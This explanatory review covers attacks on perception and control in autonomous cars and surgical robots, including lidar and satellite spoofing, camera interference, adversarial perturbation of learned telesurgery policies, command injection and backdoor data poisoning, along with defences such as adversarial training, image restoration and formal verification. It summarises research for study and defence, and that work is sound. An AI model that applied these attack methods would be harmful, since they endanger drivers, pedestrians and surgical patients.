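A lidar cannot easily distinguish a false laser pulse from a real reflection. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that both arrive through the same physical channel, and that the attacker doesn't have to touch the sensor or its data connection. False pulses can make the lidar detect objects that don't exist or drown out the reflections from real ones. The attacker needs a line of sight, special equipment and, for some methods, knowledge of how the lidar scans.

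Earlier lidar spoofing experiments worked only at 5 km/h or less and from no more than 15 metres away. Newer lidars also defeat many of the older methods by varying the timing of their pulses or checking them for a kind of fingerprint. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame both the earlier limits and these defences. From the roadside, they aimed at a car from 110 metres away as it approached at 60 km/h. They hid objects from its lidar at least 96% of the time until it was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. A second method, made for lidars that check fingerprints, worked every time until the car was 40 metres away. The experiments assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height.

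In another test by Sato and colleagues, the driving software controlling the vehicle failed to detect a mock parked car and hit it. They ran this test at 5 km/h to avoid damage, so they have demonstrated the sensor failure at road speed but not a resulting collision at that speed.

Some vehicles also find their position by matching lidar scans to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes how false lidar signals caused positioning errors in a real robot during a long drive. Satellite navigation receivers calculate position from the timing of very faint radio signals, so a stronger false signal nearby can shift the result. Khan and colleagues list navigation errors among the effects. Cars usually combine satellite data with motion sensors, which can limit a sudden false jump in position, but some attacks target this combination too.

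Cameras are vulnerable to sound and electromagnetic interference. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated three attacks on the cameras of automated cars, using the CARLA driving simulator. The first imitates the blur caused when sound disturbs the motion sensor in a camera's image stabiliser. The second adds the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference can produce in a camera's circuits. The third inserts faint patterns that make a detector report objects that aren't there, and it requires access to the digital image. The attacker could not access or query the driving networks. The cars' lidar kept working normally.

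Transfuser and Interfuser, two publicly released networks that turn sensor readings directly into driving, each drove a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser score | Interfuser score |
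|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Strong interference, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 13 |
| Strong interference, every 11th frame | 22 | 100 |

Blurring every frame made both cars almost useless, even with a working lidar. Blurring every 11th frame, about twice a second, still lowered Transfuser's score to 36, the score that two collisions with other vehicles would give.

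The interference results are erratic. Transfuser had a perfect score with interference in every fourth frame but did badly with it in only every eleventh. Interfuser did better in three of its attacked runs than in its clean run, in which it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Each score seems to come from a single run, and on one short route one collision changes a score by 40%. The collapse under constant blur is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences may depend on which frames the interference hit.

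Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², that checks overlapping camera views and consecutive frames for consistency. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it was trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and the attacker did not try to evade it. Methods that relied only on departures from clean images detected the blur but could not distinguish the other two attacks from normal images. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that AD² would catch a new attack.

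### Altered video in robotic surgery

In 2001, a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line. Telesurgery has recently moved towards commercial 5G and fibre networks, which are cheaper and reach more places but give outsiders more opportunities to interfere. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what might happen if a learned policy handled part of such an operation under a surgeon's supervision and an attacker altered its video. Hospitals don't yet use such policies.

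Their attacker knows the policy's parameters and can change each video frame before it reaches the policy, but can't send commands to the robot. The attack assumes that the policy reads the transmitted video. A policy that runs beside the robot and is wired directly to the camera would not be exposed to this attack.

Jin and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on demonstrations by an experienced operator. ACT predicts a short sequence of movements at once, Diffusion Policy gradually turns random noise into a movement, and π₀ is a vision-language-action model. Each policy controlled a research version of the da Vinci robot in two subtasks on phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for tissue. In debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound, the gripper had to lift a piece of foam and put it in a container. In suturing, it had to push a needle through a raised artificial wound.

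The researchers compared three ways of altering the images. The first adds the same precomputed pattern to every frame. The second uses projected gradient descent to compute a new change for each frame. The third uses a small trained network to produce changes that resemble shifts in brightness or contrast. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten when the attacker wanted only to disrupt the task.

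| Images | Debridement: ACT | Debridement: Diffusion Policy | Debridement: π₀ | Suturing: ACT | Suturing: Diffusion Policy | Suturing: π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Fixed pattern | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| New change for each frame | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False lighting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random noise had little effect, as the linear example suggests. ACT and π₀ tended to fail abruptly, with the gripper shooting far past its target. Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly, but its errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle so badly that it snapped.

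The study covers 620 physical trials and reports an average 61% reduction in success, measured in percentage points. Averaged over all the main tests, success fell from about 72% on clean images to 11% under attack, so the attacks prevented roughly 85% of the successes the policies would otherwise have had.

In a second set of trials, the attacker tried to steer one joint of the robot in a chosen direction. Task success rates again fell sharply, but the fixed pattern and the frame-by-frame method hardly moved the joint in the intended direction and sometimes moved it in the opposite one. The false lighting pushed it by 1.9 to 4.6% of its normal movement per step in debridement and by less than 1% in suturing, where the phantom resisted the needle. Ruining a task is evidently much easier than taking precise control, although small pushes repeated at every step can still move an instrument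 far.

The frame-by-frame method is also less practical than its results suggest. When attacking Diffusion Policy or π₀, it took three to five seconds to compute the change for one image, which would visibly stall the video. The false lighting took 4 to 20 milliseconds, and the fixed pattern took 0.1 milliseconds.

In an informal test of whether a supervising surgeon would notice an attack in time, nine students from the laboratory watched recordings of the disrupted debridement and pressed a key when something looked wrong. On average, they took 1.8 seconds with the frame-by-frame method, 5.2 seconds with the false lighting and 6.3 seconds with the fixed pattern. The gripper's deviation from its normal path averaged 12 millimetres with both the frame-by-frame method and the fixed pattern, and 43 millimetres with the false lighting. With the false lighting and the fixed pattern, the students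 tended to react only after the gripper had drifted away or missed its grasp, so they were probably noticing the robot's movement rather than the altered image. An experienced surgeon might react sooner, but would not have been told to expect a problem, as the students were.

Jin and colleagues then tried two defences with ACT on debridement. JPEG compression, which discards fine image detail, raised successes from six to eight out of ten under the fixed pattern and from zero to three under the frame-by-frame method. It did not help against the false lighting, because compression preserves broad changes in brightness. Adversarial training, in which the policy also learns from attacked images, cut the success rate on clean images from 0.9 to 0.3. The retrained policy succeeded in three trials out of ten under the fixed pattern, compared with six without any defence, and in two under the frame-by-frame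 method and none under the false lighting.

With ten trials per condition, the rise from six to eight could easily be chance, and a condition with zero successes could still have a true success rate of up to about 30%. The drop from nine to three is harder to attribute to chance. The camera was mounted outside the scene rather than on an endoscope, and nobody has tested these attacks on a living patient.

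The assumption that the attacker knows the model's parameters is a more serious limit, although it becomes more realistic as developers publish their models. Jin and colleagues also tested π₀ with attacks designed for ACT. The false lighting still disrupted suturing, but the fixed pattern transferred poorly. Neither attack worked well when moved from debridement to suturing, so an attacker would at least have to know the task.

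### Commands and vehicle networks

An attacker can disrupt a robot by changing its commands, without having to fool a neural network. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this on RAVEN II, a surgical robot that universities use for research. The researchers placed a computer on the network between the operator's console and the robot. From there, an attacker could read messages and insert false ones, or intercept all traffic and alter it. The researchers considered changes to the surgeon's commands, changes to the video and touch feedback sent to the surgeon, and a complete takeover of the robot.

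In experiments, twenty engineering students used a robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, and simple interference made this difficult. Three participants finished in 33 to 65 seconds without added delay, but needed 154 to 361 seconds when each command arrived 100 to 500 milliseconds late. The robot was awkward but still usable when 55% of individual messages were lost, and almost unusable at 90%.

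Bonaci and colleagues could also make the robot ignore the operator and follow other commands. A single false message was enough to trigger its emergency stop, which protects the patient from a malfunctioning robot but also gives an attacker an efficient way to interrupt an operation. The researchers found that existing security methods could block some of the attacks without noticeably slowing the robot. Researchers still use RAVEN II for such work. For example, *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) is about detecting false commands.

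Cars contain dozens of small computers that exchange messages over internal networks. Many of these networks were designed when an attacker would have needed physical access, so a computer on the network generally accepts the messages it receives as genuine. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek exploited this remotely in a Jeep Cherokee. They reached its entertainment system over the mobile phone network and, through it, sent commands to other parts of the car. They cut the power to the wheels on a motorway while a journalist, who had agreed to take part, was driving.

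Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the story appeared. The Jeep had a human driver and no learned driving system, but the same kind of intrusion could be worse in a robotaxi with nobody inside able to take over. Making the car's perception more robust would not stop it, because the false commands to the brakes or steering enter after the neural network has processed the sensor data.

### Training data and software updates

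Some attacks begin before the car or robot is in use. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes examples in the training set. If a few images contain a chosen object and a wrong label, the network may learn to make that error whenever the object appears. This hidden response is called a backdoor. One study reviewed by Khan and colleagues uses traffic cones to trigger a backdoor in a lane detector.

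To carry out data poisoning, an attacker needs access to the training data but not to the finished car. A backdoored network can have normal accuracy on clean images, so a standard test will miss the backdoor unless the test images happen to include the trigger. Khan and colleagues classify only three of their 48 studies as data poisoning, too few to judge how practical the attack is against a commercial developer. Surgical models may become more exposed as researchers pool recordings from many hospitals, since no single team can then vouch for every example.

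A compromised software update would give an attacker the widest reach. Manufacturers digitally sign updates so that a car can check that the software comes from the right source, but the signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the system that builds or signs the update. Because every car of a model may install the same file, one intrusion could affect a whole fleet at once, like the shared software faults that worried Lohn.

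### Harm outside the laboratory

Ordinary computer crime has already harmed patients. In June 2024, attackers disabled the systems of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for hospitals in London, and the hospitals had to postpone more than a thousand operations. A year later, the trust that runs King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result during the disruption had contributed to a patient's death. In April 2025, an intrusion slowed production at Masimo, a US manufacturer of patient monitors. Neither attack involved a learned model or required the attackers to understand one.

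The attacks on perception remain experiments. Nobody appears to have documented a road crash caused by an adversarial perturbation or a deliberately blinded lidar, and the surgical policies in Jin and colleagues' study have never operated on a patient. The Jeep demonstration took place on a public road but injured no one. The lack of known cases is only limited reassurance, because a brief false signal may leave no trace after a crash, and investigators could mistake its effect for an ordinary perception error.

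## Can training or cleaner inputs make a network resist noise and attack?

Developers can protect a network either by adding simulated corruptions, attacked images or a much wider range of pictures to its training data, or by cleaning each image before the network processes it. These methods can help under the conditions developers planned for, but they often help much less under others.

### Training on simulated corruptions

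In data augmentation, software picks a training image, applies a random corruption at a random severity, and keeps the original label. The training loss rises whenever fog or noise changes the network's answer, so the network learns to rely more on features that survive the damage, such as an object's outline. The method adds little computation, because blurring an image takes far less than running the network on it. In Ding and colleagues' surgical tests, retraining on smoky video removed nearly all of the drop in performance caused by smoke.

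Those networks had trained on the same kinds of corruption used to test them. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on one distortion could outperform people on that distortion but still fail on others. Training with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, gave little protection against noise that shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look similar to people.

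Training a network to handle one kind of corruption can make it worse at handling another. Dong Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that training with random pixel noise improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it in fog and at low contrast. Pixel noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog alters. AugMix, a method from Hendrycks and colleagues that blends several simple distortions in each training image, improves accuracy on some corruptions missing from the training set, but developers still have to test each expected condition separately.

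### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training replaces random corruptions with the most harmful ones an attack can find. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and the other notation is the same as for the earlier attacks. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

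Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe typical settings in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The inner loop starts from a small random change to the image and takes ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each step is at most 2/255 of the brightness range, and the total change is at most 8/255. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. This makes the old attacks out of date, so the inner loop starts again for the next batch.

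With the repeated attacks, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The method also needs a lot of data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 50,000 training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, about seven eighths of them from image generators.

A version that needs less computation uses only one attack step, but it can fail without any obvious sign. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way against changes of 12/255 still classified 80% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy under a strong attack was 0% because it had learned to resist only the one-step attack. Two modified one-step methods avoided this collapse and reached 30% and 32% accuracy under the strong attack.

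### TRADES

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already be wrong on the clean image, or it may be right on the clean image and change its answer when the attacker alters it. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues used this distinction in 2019 to write

robust error = clean error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but an attack can flip. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

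L(f(x), y) + β × maximum of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) over the allowed δ

D measures how much the network's output differs between the clean and attacked images. With β = 0, this is ordinary training. A larger β makes the output more stable under small changes to each image but usually reduces accuracy on clean images.

Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5. Their best network was right on 93.7% of clean images and 73.7% of attacked ones, so its 26.3% robust error consists of 6.3% clean error and 20% boundary error. An early copy of the public leaderboard RobustBench lists an undefended network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Its clean error is only 5.2%, but attacks can make it misclassify every image it would otherwise get right.

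### The best result so far

RobustBench ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Using the same attacks for every classifier matters because a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. For example, one network in the 2025 study of one-step training was 51% accurate under 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42% accurate under AutoAttack.

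*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in July 2026 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, or about 3% of the brightness range. The first strong result, by Madry and colleagues, was 44%. Six years later the best figure was 71%, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Progress on the leaderboard has stalled, and its newest entry dates from 2024.

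| Images | Largest change per value | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Best undefended clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet attack is half as large as the others, so its robust accuracy is not directly comparable with theirs.

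All three leaders use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a method applied to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. It freezes the network's weights and measures the average value of each internal feature over the training set. Whenever a feature is close to its average, the method replaces it with the average. These small deviations carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged.

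More computing power alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. The curve they fitted to the results levels off at about 90%. They estimate that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

Part of the limit comes from the test itself. Three members of the team, along with the language model GPT-4, examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, and some now looked like something else. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The panel was small, but its judgments suggest that a network would have to match some incorrect labels to get a perfect score on this benchmark.

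### What small images say about a car or an endoscope

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and shows one object from one of ten classes. A car's camera records millions of pixels, and the network has to find several objects and their positions. The benchmark also limits the attacker to faint changes. A sticker on a sign, thick fog or a smear of blood changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so a robust accuracy of 75% does not measure how well a network would handle them.

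In other respects, the benchmark's attacks are harsher than those on a road. The attacker knows every weight and can set each pixel exactly, which someone with a printed pattern at the roadside can't do. The benchmark is closer to the attack on telesurgery video, where Jin and colleagues assumed similar access. Even there, adversarial training gave one surgical policy very little protection and made the policy perform much worse on clean images.

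The leaderboard therefore can't provide a failure rate for a car or a surgical robot. But even on its small, well-defined version of the problem, after years of work, an attacker can still defeat the best network on about a quarter of the images. A developer who claims to have solved the harder version, in a car or a surgical robot, needs direct evidence.

### Attacks outside the training set

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the changes δ that the developer allows in the inner loop. An attacker can also rotate an object slightly, shift its colours or change a few pixels by a large amount. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2023 test in which Sihui Dai and colleagues ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths against 16 defended models. When they scored each model on the attack that hurt it most, accuracy fell below random guessing. The strongest settings heavily influence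 this worst-case score, so the result doesn't mean that mild attacks of every type would succeed. But a model with good average accuracy across attacks can still fail if the attacker can choose which one to use.

Protection against attacks also doesn't guarantee protection against weather. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, like training with pixel noise, improved results under noise and blur but worsened them in fog. That could be a bad trade-off for a car, which will encounter fog far more often than a calculated attack.

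### Larger models and more varied data

Another approach is pretraining, in which developers first train a network on a very large collection of general images, then adapt it to driving or surgery with a smaller specialised set. The large collection already includes images taken in haze, in odd lighting and with poor cameras, so developers don't have to simulate each of these conditions.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests included random noise, masks over parts of the image, altered objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions and changes of artistic style. On average, these changes fooled models 3.2% less often with ten times more training data, and 13.4% less often with a model ten times larger. At that rate, the roughly 18,000-fold increase from the smallest dataset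 to the largest would help about as much as making the model ten times larger.

The models also differed in design and training method, so these averages don't isolate the effect of size. Some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, did better than others trained on much larger but less selective collections. All the tests were black-box, so they don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who knows their weights. Zimmerli also fine-tuned several networks on attacked images, which helped with changes to an image's structure but not to its colours.

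Surgery poses another problem because general image collections contain few views from inside the body. Further training on surgical images can fill that gap, but SurgSAM2's weak results in blood and smoke suggest that it can also undo some of the benefit of the general training.

### Must a robust network be less accurate?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness can conflict however good the training is. In their simple constructed case, each example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features leans towards the right class by only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

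An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features lean toward the wrong label, so that their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the shift is too small to change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs in this setting has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

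The proof depends on the weak features carrying information that the strong one lacks, which may not be true of real images. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images of different classes in several standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two such images differ by more than 0.2 of the brightness range in at least one pixel value, while the usual attack can change each value by only 0.03. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images must therefore exist. On this view, the conflict comes from current training methods and limited data. The argument is limited, though, because the altered images that misled Bartoldson and colleagues' panel show that an image can stop fitting its label well before it is changed into an actual image of another class.

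Results with more data and larger networks support Yang's side to some extent, since accuracy on clean and attacked images has risen together. Madry and colleagues' network correctly classified 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 44% of attacked ones, while the current leader reaches 94% and 75%. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 63% in 2019 to 77% in 2024.

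Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. On clean images, the robust models were still on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the attack. In the most favourable cases, a robust model was 0.4 points more accurate. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because no figure exists for the same one. Some robust models also had extra training data, which would make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

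As of 2026, the theory shows that a conflict is possible, and no published model shows that developers can avoid it on ordinary photographs. The gap has narrowed enough to suggest that poor training and too little data caused part of it. Nobody has established how much of the rest is unavoidable.

Lower accuracy on clean images matters because most images are clean. If the best undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 0.5% of clean images and all attacked ones, and the top-ranked robust network misclassifies 6.4% of clean images and 24.7% of attacked ones, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of images are attacked. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker would choose the moment when an error does the most damage, so a lower rate of attack could still justify the defence.

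### Removing smoke from the picture

Restoring the image leaves the recognition network unchanged, so it avoids the cost of retraining. Many recent methods for smoke train a network to turn a smoky image directly into a clear one. Others use the physics of haze, either alone or combined with a network. If J is the true brightness of a point, t is the share of its light that gets through, and A is the brightness of the smoke, the camera records

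I = Jt + A(1 − t)

Solving for J gives J = (I − A + At)/t. If J is 0.3, A is 0.8 and t is 0.2, the camera records 0.70, and the formula recovers 0.3. If the software instead estimates t as 0.25, it calculates J as 0.4. Dividing by t also multiplies any noise in the recorded value, by five when t is 0.2. In very dense smoke, with t at 0.01, everything from black to white falls within two or three of a digital image's 255 brightness steps, so most of the information is lost.

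In *Seeing Through Smoke*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the quantities in this formula at every pixel. They work at Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robots. Pairs of smoky and clear images are hard to obtain from real operations, so they blended artificial smoke into 10,000 clear endoscopic images to make over 80,000 synthetic pairs.

They then recorded 5,817 real pairs with a da Vinci system. They put pig organs in a sealed chamber, kept the camera still, filled the chamber with smoke from a portable fog machine and gradually sucked the smoke out. The smoke was real, but it didn't come from burning tissue, and there was no living patient. The researchers used 3,097 pairs for further training and tested on the other 2,720, which showed different anatomy.

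The next table shows how closely the restored images matched the clear ones and how well two existing networks performed on the restored images. One network estimated depth from the endoscope's two views. The other marked the instruments, and its score is the overlap between the marked and reference areas as a share of the total area they cover.

| Images given to the networks | Similarity to clear image (decibels, higher is better) | Depth error (mm) | Instrument overlap |
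|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky, not restored | – | 47.2 | 81.2% |
| Restored by eight earlier methods (range) | 12.8–19.7 | 48.0–59.4 | 75.0–81.3% |
| Restored by Lu and colleagues' network, synthetic training only | 20.6 | 49.4 | 81.5% |
| Restored by the same network after training on real pairs | 23.6 | 47.6 | 81.8% |

Every restoration method made the depth estimates worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that the depth network's large training set had already made it fairly tolerant of smoke, and that restoration can disturb the match between the left and right views. Six of the eight earlier methods also made it harder to find the instruments. The reference areas for the instruments came from running the same recognition network on the clear images, so a perfect restoration should score close to 100%. Smoke lowered the score by about 19 percentage points, and Lu and colleagues' own network recovered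 less than one of them.

A more natural-looking image also didn't reliably produce better recognition. The earlier method with the best similarity score, 19.7 decibels, increased the depth error to 53 mm and reduced the overlap to 79.3%. Another scored only 16.4 decibels but had the best depth and overlap results of the eight. This is a reason for caution about studies that report only image quality. In *RGA-Net*, for example, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved better similarity scores than 19 other methods on two surgical datasets, but they did not test recognition or surgeons' performance. A clearer view might well help a surgeon even if it doesn't help a network, but testing that would need a separate trial.

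Results on artificial smoke may also be too optimistic. Sheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *SurgiATM* that models can restore images with synthetic smoke very well but do worse on real smoke. They added the physical formula to the output stage of existing networks, which generally reduced restoration errors across ten methods and three surgical datasets.

### Can restoration invent or erase anatomy?

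Where smoke hides the tissue completely, a restoration network can only fill the gap with tissue typical of its training images. If most of those images show a smooth surface, it may show one where there is a small vessel. A network that learned to produce sharp, realistic images may add texture or an edge that isn't there. Lu and colleagues warn that smoke can resemble anatomical texture, and that training without matched pairs often distorts structures or shifts colours.

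None of the three desmoking studies reports how often desmoking removed a duct or vessel or added a false one, and the usual scores would barely change if it did. A vessel 3 pixels wide and 100 pixels long covers less than 0.1% of a 512-by-640-pixel image. If restoration replaced it with background that differed in brightness by 0.3, a similarity score of 23.6 decibels would fall by less than 0.1 decibels. Yet that vessel could be the most important object in view for a surgeon about to cut or a learned policy guiding the instrument.

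Restoring images has also worked poorly against deliberate attacks. Some researchers add noise to an attacked image and then use an image generator to remove both the noise and the attack, but Talluri reports that this defense failed once attackers calculated the gradients correctly.

Lu and colleagues' network also outputs a map of the smoke, which software could use to mark the smoky areas as unseen instead of filling them in. Suctioning out the smoke takes longer and can interrupt the operation, but it lets the camera record the tissue itself.

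## Can robustness be proved mathematically?

A better attack could lower the robust accuracies on RobustBench. A certificate instead proves that no change within a stated size, usually at most ε per pixel value, can alter the network's prediction for a given image.

Testing cannot prove that a model is robust, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Even if an attacker can only raise or lower each value by one brightness step, or leave it unchanged, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 3^150,528 variants. A harmful change may therefore exist even if an attack fails to find one.

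A certificate covers a single input, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which they also have a proof. If an image has no proof, either a harmful change exists or the program looking for the proof was too slow or too imprecise.

### Following a range of inputs through a network

The simplest way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single number. For example, a tiny network might have two brightness values as inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. Its first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), where max(0, ·), called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer computes the score y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.15, and a score above zero means "stop sign". For these inputs, y is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.45.

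If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The score is at least 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.05, so no change within this limit can prevent the stop sign from being detected.

For changes of up to 0.2, the same steps put h₁ between 0.4 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0 and 0.6, which gives a lower bound of −0.35 on the score. The true minimum is 0.05, so the score stays positive, but this bound is too loose to prove it. The bound combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.3, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, although x₁ cannot have both values at once. Similarly, x − x is always zero, but if x lies between 0.3 and 0.7, subtracting that range from itself gives −0.4 to 0.4. In a deep network, this excess tends to grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

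Linear relaxation reduces the excess by keeping track of how each value depends on the inputs. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and over that range h₂ never rises above the straight line 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting both into the score gives

y ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.30

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals −0.05. This is much closer to the true value but is still not a proof.

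Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the score is 2x₂ − 0.15, which is at least 0.05. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.15, which is at least 0.25. The score is positive in both cases, so the stop sign is safe against changes of 0.2. This method can take a lot of computing time, because each split can double the number of cases, and thirty splits can produce more than a billion.

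### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The α refers to the slopes of the straight lines, which the program adjusts to tighten the bounds, and the β to extra terms that include each case's conditions in the calculation. It had the highest score at VNN-COMP (2021), the annual competition for such programs, and won again in 2026. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run it from a commercial toolbox.

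*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's rules and results. Eleven teams submitted tools, compared with eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each verifier receives a network, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track. The table gives some of its results.

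| Task | Network parameters | Time limit per property | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | about 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
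| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but their internal operations are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the benchmark's designers removed the images that a simple method could certify or an attack could break. The counts are therefore not failure rates for each kind of network.

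The traffic sign benchmark is the most relevant to driving and had the worst result. α,β-CROWN found a harmful change for 36 of the 45 properties and could not prove any of the others, although the best of the three networks classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark uses only nine images, each at five strengths of attack, and the networks are an unusual type with most of their weights restricted to +1 or −1 to save computing power. α,β-CROWN did better on a simplified version of the object detector YOLO that takes 52-by-52-pixel images, proving for 66 of 72 properties that at least one predicted box would still identify the object.

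Certified accuracy is available for six image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. The classifiers are trained on attacked images with a penalty for wide interval bounds, which makes proofs easier to find. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best has 83.5% clean accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy. For changes of up to 8/255, these figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. The RobustBench leader has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attacks of that size. A future attack could lower the leader's 75.3%, but none of that size can lower the certified 35.5%. However, the certified network misclassifies 43% of undisturbed images, while the leader misclassifies only 25% of attacked ones. A developer would have to value the guarantee very highly to choose the certified network.

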